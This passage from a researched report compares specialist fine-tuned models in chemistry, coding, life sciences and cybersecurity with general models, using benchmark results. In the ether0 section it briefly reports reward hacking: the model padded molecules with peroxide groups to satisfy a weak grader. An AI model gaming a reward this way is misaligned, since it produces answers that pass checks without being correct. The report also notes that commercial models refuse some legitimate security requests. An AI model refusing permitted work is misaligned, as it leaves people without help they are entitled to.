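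### Newer models

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on October 30 and was still the newest version listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in late November. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps four of the six risk tests from June, including TroubleshootingBench and virology troubleshooting. It replaces the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four others, including two on predicting what a protein will do. It also has its own sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In June, OpenAI had relied on GPT-5.5's assessment for self-improvement.

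The next general model improved genomics analysis more than life sciences training had. GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% on GeneBench-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%, a gain of 16.7 points that removed 19% of the errors. Life sciences training had removed about 2% of GPT-5.5's errors on the original GeneBench. The two versions of the test differ, and Sol used its highest reasoning setting, but the gap is so wide that these differences are unlikely to reverse the result. A laboratory that wanted better genomics analysis in June 2026 would have done better to wait five weeks for Sol.

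The gain from one generation to the next varies a lot, though. The previous step, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, added only 3.1 points on GeneBench-Pro, eliminating 3% of the errors. The LifeSciBench comparison left out Anthropic's models, but GeneBench-Pro gives some idea of how they compare with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%, four points more than GPT-5.5. If life sciences training had added about as much on GeneBench-Pro as on the original test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would have scored around 13%, still below Claude Opus 4.8, a general model.

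General models have also made progress on proteins, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its base model both did badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, describes general GPT-6 models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs bound to their targets, across five targets. This result can't be compared directly with the 3.1% from June, because designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking the one that binds out of five. But it does mean developers can't treat the low June scores as a lasting limit on what general models can do with proteins, with or without specialist training.

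## Chemistry models trained from small open models

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored only 2.4 points higher than its base model on medicinal chemistry. Small open models have gained far more from chemistry training. On some tasks, they went from getting every answer wrong to getting well over half right. They started low because chemists write molecules in notations that rarely appear in ordinary text. Chemistry also suits reinforcement learning because a program can check many of the answers.

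Three specialised models show how large these gains can be. Researchers at Ohio State University released LlaSMol in 2024. In 2025, Google released TxGemma, and FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released ether0.

### Writing a molecule and checking an answer

The most common notation, SMILES, writes a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol is CCO, two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left out. OCC is also ethanol, read from the other end. Larger molecules can be written in many ways, so chemists use software such as RDKit, a free program, to convert each molecule to a single standard spelling. RDKit also rejects strings that don't describe a possible molecule.

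In retrosynthesis, the model is given a product and has to name ingredients that would react to make it. Suppose the product is aspirin, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, and the recorded ingredients are salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. The simplest scoring method converts the model's molecules and the recorded ones to a standard form, then gives one point if they all match and zero otherwise. An answer with acetyl chloride in place of acetic anhydride would score zero, even though that reaction also makes aspirin.

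FutureHouse's scoring of ether0 accepts other routes, which is fairer to unusual answers. One program first looks up each proposed ingredient in catalogues of molecules that chemists can buy. A second program, the Molecular Transformer, predicts what the ingredients would produce, and the answer counts as correct if the prediction matches the target. However, the Molecular Transformer predicted the right product for only 64.1% of FutureHouse's test reactions, so some good answers probably fail and some bad ones pass.

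### LlaSMol and three million examples

*LlaSMol* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned four open models on SMolInstruct, a collection of 3.3 million questions and answers covering 14 chemistry tasks. Mistral 7B performed best. The training used low-rank adapters, which adjusted the equivalent of 0.58% of the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, along with results from the best program built for each task alone.

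| Task | Mistral 7B | LlaSMol | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Purpose-built program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical name to SMILES | 0.0 | 70.1 | 3.3 | 17.7 | 73.5 |
| SMILES to molecular formula | 0.0 | 93.2 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 100.0 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 0.0 | 63.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 |
| Predict the ingredients | 0.0 | 32.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 47.0 |
| Description to molecule | 0.0 | 19.2 | 6.4 | 12.3 | 31.7 |

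A 7B model beat the strongest general models of early 2024 by up to 84 points. But existing purpose-built programs, most of them much smaller than a language model, outperformed it on all five tasks, including reaction prediction.

Some of LlaSMol's other gains are less impressive than they look. On a test of predicting whether compounds block HIV, its score rose from 7.1% to 96.7%. The other three LlaSMol models also scored 96.7%, as did Galactica, one of the base models, before fine-tuning on SMolInstruct. All five probably answered "no" every time, which would score well because few compounds in the test work against HIV. On predicting whether a drug enters the brain, LlaSMol scored 74.6%, slightly below Claude 3 Opus at 75.1%.

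The quality of the training data mattered a great deal. When Yu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in the same way on an older collection of 1.3 million chemistry instructions, it predicted the right ingredients only 7.4% of the time. The base model mattered too. Llama 2 7B trained on SMolInstruct predicted products with 47.1% accuracy, 16 percentage points lower than the Mistral version.

### TxGemma and the behaviour of drugs

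Google fine-tuned Gemma 2 on about 7.1 million examples from 66 drug-development tasks (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025, *TxGemma*). Most of the tasks involve predicting a property of a drug, such as whether the gut absorbs it. Google trained the model on the full dataset 12 times, for a total of 67 billion tokens.

Many of the results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a drug with the property above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

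| Task | Gemma 2 27B | TxGemma 27B | Purpose-built program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption in the gut | 0.783 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Entry into the brain | 0.546 | 0.907 | 0.915 |
| Risk of liver injury | 0.627 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Risk to heart rhythm | 0.500 | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Success in a phase 1 trial | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.576 |

Gemma 2 scored close to chance on most of these tasks, while TxGemma scored close to or above the best purpose-built programs. The gain was small for predicting trial results, probably because a trial can fail for reasons that have little to do with the drug's structure.

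TxGemma did badly at retrosynthesis. Gemma 2 27B got none of the questions right, and TxGemma 27B, the fine-tuned version, got 8.4% right, compared with 41.5% for a purpose-built program. The smallest TxGemma, with 2 billion weights, got 28.7%, so a larger base model did not help here.

The training also damaged the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the score fell from 75.4% for Gemma 2 27B to 53.6% for TxGemma. Google trained a second version on a mix of 30% drug data and 70% general instruction data. That version scored 73.9% on MMLU, but its results on the drug tasks were typically about 11% worse than the first version's.

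TxGemma was a better starting point than Gemma 2 for further training. Google fine-tuned both to predict serious side effects in clinical trials from the drug's structure, using up to 14,368 examples. TxGemma needed less than a tenth of the data to match Gemma 2's performance. Medical pretraining added almost nothing in a similar experiment by Jeong and colleagues, perhaps because their base models had already learned what was in the medical texts. By contrast, Gemma 2's training data contained few of the molecules in the drug data.

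Google compared TxGemma with earlier drug models on these tasks, so the scores don't show how it ranked against the frontier models of 2025. The paper's summary says TxGemma beat OpenAI's o3-mini on ChemBench, a broad test of chemistry knowledge, but the system tested was Agentic-Tx, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro does the reasoning and can call on 18 tools, some of them based on TxGemma. Agentic-Tx scored 84.5% on a 236-question version of ChemBench, four questions more than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which scored 82.8%. Two generations of general progress had added more, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 74.9%.

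### ether0 and reinforcement learning

FutureHouse trained its chemistry model from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes 640,730 training problems, although its conference version gives 577,790. The problems include predicting reactions, working out a molecule's structure and changing a molecule to make it dissolve better.

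Training had four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned Mistral on 14,021 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. R1 got fewer than 1% of the problems right on many tasks, and the team kept its wrong answers, because the aim was only to teach the model to reason and to reply in SMILES.
2. They made seven copies and trained each on one group of tasks with reinforcement learning.
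3. They collected 186,010 correct answers from those runs and used them to fine-tune a single model.
4. They ran reinforcement learning on all the tasks together, using 384 high-end chips for four days.

In the reinforcement learning stages, an attempt usually earns 1 if it is in the right format and correct, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares it with the group of attempts the model made at the same problem:

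advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all attempts at a problem fail or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. This could happen with up to 90% of the problems in a batch, so the team kept returning to problems that the model solved only some of the time.

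In an early experiment, the team skipped the first stage and trained a model on retrosynthesis by reinforcement learning alone. Its measured accuracy started at zero and rose as it found correct answers by chance. A developer therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning will fail just because a model scores zero on a short test.

The model also learned to exploit weak graders. With some early versions, it added peroxide groups just to reach a required number of oxygen atoms. The team responded by rejecting any molecule with rings or small groups of atoms not found in their databases of known molecules.

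ether0 beat the frontier models it faced, including o1 and Claude, on every type of problem that required it to write a molecule. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The training set had far fewer multiple-choice questions, and a problem with many correct answers gives the model more to explore and less to memorise.

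The most relevant result for a fine-tuning service is how little data ether0 needed. It reached 70% accuracy at predicting reaction products after 46,000 examples, which would fit in one file under OpenAI's limit of 50,000. FutureHouse's *ether0* announcement gives an average of about 50,000 examples per task. The Molecular Transformer, trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from patents, scored 64.1% on the same test. That comparison favours ether0 because its training reactions came from the same source as the test. But when the team retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's reactions, its accuracy stayed below 30%.

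ether0 lost its base model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. Like TxGemma, it became much better at a set of tasks and worse at nearly everything else.

### Learning the notation or learning the chemistry

A model that scores zero before fine-tuning may not know the chemistry, or it may only be unable to write the answer. Yu and colleagues' results help separate the two because they also show how often each model's answer was a possible molecule. On retrosynthesis, 98.0% of Mistral 7B's answers were possible molecules after it saw one worked example, but none were correct. LlaSMol's gain on that task therefore can't have come from learning to write valid SMILES, though Mistral may have been copying molecules from the question, which would also count as valid. On converting names to SMILES, only 40.3% of Mistral's answers were possible molecules, compared with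 99.6% of LlaSMol's, so learning the notation was a larger part of that gain.

Some of what LlaSMol learned was tied to standard SMILES notation. When Yu and colleagues trained it on the same chemistry written in non-standard SMILES, its accuracy at predicting reaction products fell from 63.3% to 53.7%. With SELFIES, another notation, accuracy was 40.4%, although every answer was a possible molecule.

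*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand the structure that a SMILES string describes. It has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. The model has to count features such as rings, say which atoms belong to them, or design a molecule that meets given conditions. A program works out every answer from the structure, so a model can't succeed by remembering published measurements. The table gives the percentage correct for some of the 38 open models tested.

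| Model | Chemistry training | Overall | Counting | Locating atoms | Designing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma 27B | Yes | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| ether0 | Yes | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| ChemDFM-R 14B | Yes | 8.7 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | No | 22.7 | 23.0 | 16.5 | 29.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning | No | 26.5 | 29.1 | 22.3 | 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | No | 47.5 | 46.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 |

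These were the three best chemistry models. ether0 did best at designing molecules, the part of the test closest to its training, but almost never located the right atoms. Chemistry training generally lowered scores on this test. ChemDFM-R, a newer chemistry model trained to reason, was the only one to score higher than its base model, by a small margin.

Poor formatting accounts for some of the chemistry models' lower scores. On average, they gave the right kind of answer, such as a whole number when asked to count, 18 percentage points less often than their base models, so their scores may understate their knowledge of molecules. General models also rely to some extent on familiar spellings of molecules. The ten best all did worse when Bartmann and colleagues rewrote the same molecules in less common SMILES.

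A model can predict a reaction's product without knowing how the reaction happens. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models predict the next single step of a reaction. GPT-5 got 34.5% right, while the specialised chemistry model ChemDFM-R got 1.6%, even though it is good at predicting final products. Specialised models seem to have learned which reactants go with which products, which is useful but doesn't transfer well to new kinds of question.

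### What general reasoning models can do

General models improved at chemistry when developers trained them to reason before answering. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChemIQ, a test of reading and reasoning about molecules. To measure the effect of reasoning, it tested o3-mini at three levels of effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning limits from 128 to 32,768 tokens. According to Bartmann and colleagues, general models had saturated many of ChemIQ's tasks by January 2026. On the harder MolecularIQ, raising gpt-oss-120b from medium to high effort added 21 points without further training.

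Reaction prediction has been harder for general models. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in August 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna but not stronger models such as Claude Fable 5. The scores below are percentages, averaged over different wordings of each question.

| Task | ChemDFM-R | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 68.0 | 49.7 | 5.7 |
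| Drug enters the brain, yes or no | 84.1 | 79.9 | 52.5 |
| Compound blocks HIV, yes or no | 72.5 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| Balance a chemical equation | 46.7 | 87.5 | 74.5 |

The yes-or-no scores barely distinguish ChemDFM-R from Claude. A model could score 77.0% on the brain test or 70.0% on the HIV test by giving the same answer to every question, and several weaker models got one of those scores that way. The general models were far ahead at balancing equations, which takes careful arithmetic more than knowledge of reactions.

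ChemDFM-R's 18-point lead over Claude on reaction products is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions, but it is much smaller than LlaSMol's lead of about 60 points over Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The two tests used different questions, and newer general models may have been pretrained on more of the published reactions. Not every recent general model has caught up. GPT-5.6 Luna got 3.3% on retrosynthesis, compared with 49.7% for ChemDFM-R.

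The largest remaining lead is in planning a whole synthesis, where the model must work back through several reactions to available ingredients. In *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026), the specialist model ReTriP, trained partly with reinforcement learning, solved 39.7% of the problems, while GLM-5, a general model with 744 billion weights, solved 1.8%. ChemDFM-R solved 0.5%, so training on single reactions had not taught it to plan a series of them. Some of ReTriP's lead arose because it had learned the test's rules about which ingredients count as available and the other models had not.

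## Coding models, from Codex to general models that code

In 2021 OpenAI's general language models could hardly write a working program, so OpenAI trained a separate model on code. By March 2026 it had merged its coding models back into its general ones. Coding has the longest record of any field in which developers have trained specialist models. As in chemistry, a program can check many of the answers.

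### What Codex learned from GitHub

OpenAI made the first Codex by training its GPT models further on Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues collected files from 54 million public projects, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes and trained the models for 100 billion tokens (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021).

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each one gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the function against an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones.

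Besides pass@1, they measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate this, the researchers had the model write n programs for each problem, usually 200, and counted the number c that worked. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k programs from n, the estimate for one problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 20 of 200 programs work, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 66%. The test score is the average over all the problems.

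| Model | Code in its training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in any of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 12B | Very little | 0.0 | Near 0 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 8% of its general data | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex, 12B | 100 billion further tokens | 28.8 | 70.2 |
| Codex-S, 12B | The same, plus correct standalone functions | 37.7 | 77.5 |

The base model solved almost no problems even with 100 attempts, so training on code must have added an ability that it lacked. Starting from GPT made the training faster, but Chen and colleagues saw no improvement in the results over starting without a pretrained model, possibly because they had so much code. Codex therefore shows the effect of training on far more new data than a customer could upload to a fine-tuning service.

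GPT-J, a general model from outside OpenAI, had learned some programming from the code in its pretraining data. Specialising was more efficient, since a Codex model with one-twentieth as many weights did about as well. But a developer could now get a general model to code by adding code to its pretraining data, and most large models today are pretrained on a lot of code.

### Code Llama and the end of HumanEval

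Code training had a similarly large effect on a newer base model. *Code Llama* (2023) describes a family of coding models that Meta built from Llama 2. The 7B version specialised in Python beat Llama 2 70B on HumanEval, so code training raised the score more than a tenfold increase in size did. The best Code Llama model scored 67%.

Meditron-7B, a medical model also made from Llama 2, gained little or nothing on exam questions. Llama 2 had probably learned a larger share of what it could about medicine than about programming, so training on code could add more.

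HumanEval can no longer show gains of this size. LayerLens, a company that tests models, gives the general model GPT-5.4 a score of 95.7% on what appears to be HumanEval. That matches 157 correct answers out of 164, so a specialized model with a perfect score would beat it by only seven problems. The problems have also been public since 2021, so it is hard to rule out that models have trained on them. Some are no harder than a simple job-interview question, while programmers now ask models to change whole projects.

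### GPT-5-Codex on small fixes and large changes

SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's work. It gives the model an open-source project's code and a real bug report, then runs tests to check whether the model's changes fixed the problem. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version, was the main coding test when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Five weeks later, on September 15, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) lists building whole projects, adding features, debugging, reviewing code and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) among the training tasks. The scores below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* and Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*.

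| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 74.5 | +1.7 | 6% |
| OpenAI's refactoring test | 33.9 | 51.3 | +17.4 | 26% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about eight problems, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 74.9% at its own launch, higher than the coding model, but OpenAI had left out 23 problems that would not run on its systems. If GPT-5 did equally well on the other 477 in both tests, it solved only about seven of the 23 when they were later included.

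The gain on refactoring is ten times as large as the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Half of the fixes in that benchmark change about ten lines of code or fewer, and GPT-5 was already good at those. One of OpenAI's refactoring tasks changed 3,541 lines in 232 files. GPT-5 had more room to improve on such tasks, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5-Codex specifically on large refactors, so the test resembled the training.

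On requests from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the 10% that took the least work, but spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing for the 10% that took the most. Some of the refactoring gain may therefore come from working longer on hard tasks.

### OpenAI merges its coding models into GPT-5.4

For the next few months, OpenAI alternated between releasing general and coding models. *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026) dates GPT-5.1 to November 12, 2025 and the next coding release, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to a week later. GPT-5.2-Codex followed, then GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex beat both GPT-5.2-Codex and the general GPT-5.2, according to Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026).

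GPT-5.4 ended the Codex series in March. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls it the first of the company's main reasoning models to incorporate the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and says the name is partly meant to simplify the choice between models. In April Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* identifies GPT-5.3-Codex as the last separate coding model. OpenAI still makes separate models for life sciences and for finding software flaws, and it restricts who can use them.

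The table compares the last coding specialist with the general models before and after it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran three of the tests, and OpenAI ran the others. In Terminal-Bench, a model does tasks by typing commands. SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual are related to SWE-bench Verified, and GDPval covers professional work such as spreadsheets and presentations.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
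|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenAI | 62.2 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Cursor | 60.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cursor | 68.3 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| CursorBench | Cursor | 56.5 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| GDPval | OpenAI | 70.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |

GPT-5.3-Codex led for about a month, until GPT-5.4 matched or beat it on every test except OpenAI's run of Terminal-Bench. The specialist model scored 2.2 points higher there, a difference that could be due to chance even on a test of 500 tasks. The three models' SWE-Bench Pro scores are nearly the same.

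GPT-5.3-Codex led GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench by 15 points when OpenAI ran the test and by four when Cursor did. Each company used its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex, the first model in the series, for its own Codex products. If it also trained the later models for those products, part of their measured gain was skill with OpenAI's tools that did not fully carry over to Cursor's. OpenAI's safety filters had a smaller effect. They blocked three tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex and five for GPT-5.4, which Cursor counted as failures.

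OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained GPT-5.4 on, so these scores don't prove that the coding training caused the improvement. They do show that a general model could gain the specialist's ability without an obvious loss elsewhere. GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval. Unlike chemistry models such as ether0, GPT-5.3-Codex had not lost much of its general ability, at least on GDPval, which probably made it easier to merge into a general model.

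### Composer, a specialist built on another company's model

Cursor had no general model of its own when it began training coding specialists. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of training:

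1. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi on a large data mix made up mostly of code, at first in stretches of 32,000 tokens and later of 256,000, so that the model could work with large projects. It finished this stage with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that the finished model would have. Cursor never used the same task twice.

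Besides rewarding correct code, Cursor penalised long solutions. The penalty grew fastest at the start, so that the model would be quick on easy tasks but could still take hundreds of steps on hard ones. Unlike FutureHouse with ether0, Cursor did not divide each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only slightly, for reasons such as length, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would make these small differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

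In medicine, continued pretraining often added little. Cursor tested whether it helped with code by giving a smaller Qwen coding model three different amounts of it, then training each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning seems to have helped Composer 2 solve new tasks, as well as making it more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Greater reliability alone would have raised its average score but not the share of tasks it solved in at least one of several attempts, and both rose throughout training.

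| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | +25.3 | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | +14.4 | 27% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | +8.6 | 25% |

Cursor ran all of these tests in its own harness, which Composer 2 had trained in and Kimi had not. Moonshot reports higher scores for Kimi, 50.8% on Terminal-Bench and 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Using those scores reduces the Terminal-Bench gain to 11 points and almost eliminates the SWE-bench Multilingual gain. Unequal prompting similarly inflated the apparent gains of medical models.

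The largest gain was on CursorBench, Cursor's own test. Its tasks come from requests that Cursor's engineers made while working, so the instructions are short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines. It probably reflects programmers' daily work better than SWE-bench does, but it also tests Cursor's kind of work in Cursor's software, which is what Composer 2 was trained to do.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi base model. Cursor says its own additional training used 85% of the model's total computing. If Moonshot's training of Kimi accounts for the other 15%, Cursor used more than five times as much computing as Moonshot did. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues allowed for further training worth 10% of pretraining. Because Cursor used so much computing, Composer 2.5 shows what a well-funded company can do with an open model rather than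 what someone could do with a fine-tuning service.

### Moonshot catches up and Cursor moves ahead again

In July 2026 Cursor published scores for Composer, newer Kimi models and the leading general models on an updated test, CursorBench 3.1. Cursor calculated costs from each model's published prices.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base of both Composer models | 31.9 | $0.87 |
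| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7 | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | $0.56 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 63.8 | $7.59 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3 | $4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9 | $18.02 |

The update added bug-finding, planning, code review and questions about how existing code works. Composer 2's lead over its base fell from 25 points to 20, and the share of errors removed fell from 40% to 30%. Its training apparently helped more with writing and editing code than with some of the added tasks.

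According to handyai's *Model Drop*, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, about a month after Composer 2. K2.6 scored 16 points higher than K2.5, roughly three-quarters of the gain from Cursor's training. Kimi K2.7 Code then matched Composer 2. A customer who had waited for Moonshot's next models would have had most of that gain within weeks and all of it by July.

Cursor also made progress, by training further on the same older base, Kimi K2.5. Its Composer 2.5 scored 31 points above that base, removing 46% of its errors, and stayed more than ten points ahead of K2.7 Code. This restored the lead that one specialist had lost to Moonshot's newer models.

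Outside results for Composer 2.5 are good but more mixed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, and second for both time and cost per task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, handyai lists it at 79.8%, between GPT-5.5 at 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5%. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 69.3%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5. Many Terminal-Bench tasks are abstract puzzles, such as working out chess moves, and have little in common with the work Cursor trained it for.

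Lower cost is the most durable advantage of specialist coding models. Composer 2.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5 on CursorBench 3.1 for an eighth of the price. Claude Fable 5 scored almost ten points higher than Composer 2.5 but cost 33 times as much. No general model in the comparison scored above 32% for less than a dollar per task.

Training explains only part of that saving. Composer 2.5 used about a fifth as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.8 to reach a similar score, which is consistent with the penalty for long solutions. But it used only 15% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5. Composer 2 has the same number of weights as Kimi K2.5 and used 50% more tokens per task, yet its listed cost was a third lower. The two models should cost about the same to run per token, so the companies' pricing choices probably explain much of that difference.

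### How Cursor's coding data ended up in Grok

Cursor's next model after Composer 2.5 was a general one. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total computing, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which gave Cursor access to far more chips.

The joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on July 8, 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes how the coding work carried over:

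- The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, recording how people and AI agents work on code. Cursor added science problems, research papers and other professional work so that the model would not be only a coder.
- Reinforcement learning used realistic software tasks alongside other kinds of work. Many had to be hard enough that even frontier models failed.
- Groups of AI agents built the tasks. Engineers described a problem and how to check the solution, and the agents constructed and tested the rest. Cursor describes this as one way it used its previous model to speed up work on the next.

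This is the most detailed public account of a company reusing a specialist model's training in a general model. OpenAI may have done something similar with GPT-5.4, though it has published much less about how. Companies have an incentive to do this because, once they have paid for the data and tasks, adding them to the next general model costs relatively little. The general model also benefits from a base that is newer and often larger than that of a specialist released a few months earlier.

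Even so, Grok 4.5 was a general model that leaned strongly towards code. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI promoted it more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot. Cursor kept selling Composer 2.5, the smaller, cheaper specialist model, and promised more models of that size.

Merging the data also compromised CursorBench, because an earlier copy of Cursor's own code accidentally went into Grok 4.5's training and gave the model an unknown advantage on the test. Cursor left that score out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for later models and began a larger update of the test. Cursor had said in its March report that using private engineering sessions completely avoided contamination, but this is true only while the company keeps its own code out of the training data.

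By November 2026 Cursor was comparing its newest model only with other general models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives these scores, each at a high or maximum effort setting:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 57.9 |

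Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in all three tests, by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It had a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours, so the gain can't be credited to coding data alone. Claude Fable 5.1 still beat it by more than five points on CursorBench, although Anthropic didn't have Cursor's user sessions to train on. Private data from a company's own product therefore didn't guarantee a lead even on that company's own test. The Cursor name was dropped, as Codex's separate models were, when the editor became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The editor kept the harness that had made it popular.

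## Small open models trained for cybersecurity

In 2025 and 2026, companies and universities trained small open models for cybersecurity, mostly on text about threats, and mostly tested their knowledge of the subject. Coding models, by contrast, learn largely by writing and running programs. Security teams want models they can run on their own machines because their data is often too sensitive to send to an outside service, and because commercial models refuse some legitimate security requests. The open models have 4 to 32 billion weights, which makes them far smaller than the security versions of frontier models that OpenAI sells.

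### What the tests ask

Nearly every team uses CTI-Bench, a test of cyber threat intelligence (knowledge of attackers and their methods). One part has 2,500 multiple-choice questions. In another, root-cause mapping, the model must match each of 1,000 descriptions of real software flaws to the type of weakness that caused it, using a public catalogue. For example, if a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory, the correct match is "out-of-bounds write".

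CyberMetric consists of multiple-choice questions based on standards, books and research papers. Most teams use a version with 500 or 2,000 questions. SecEval has about 2,200 questions, which GPT-4 wrote from textbooks and official documentation. Some of these questions have several right answers.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of these tests measure recall. A model could score well on all three without being able to investigate a break-in or carry one out, since both take many steps with real tools.

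As in medicine, some gains come from learning the expected answer format. Huang (2025), in *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge*, trained Llama 3 on 8,000 CyberMetric questions and tested it on another 2,000. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 84%. But Cisco measured 85% for Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning on CyberMetric's 500-question version, with five worked examples in the prompt. The Llama versions and questions differ, but most of the 47-point gain probably came from learning to answer with a letter.

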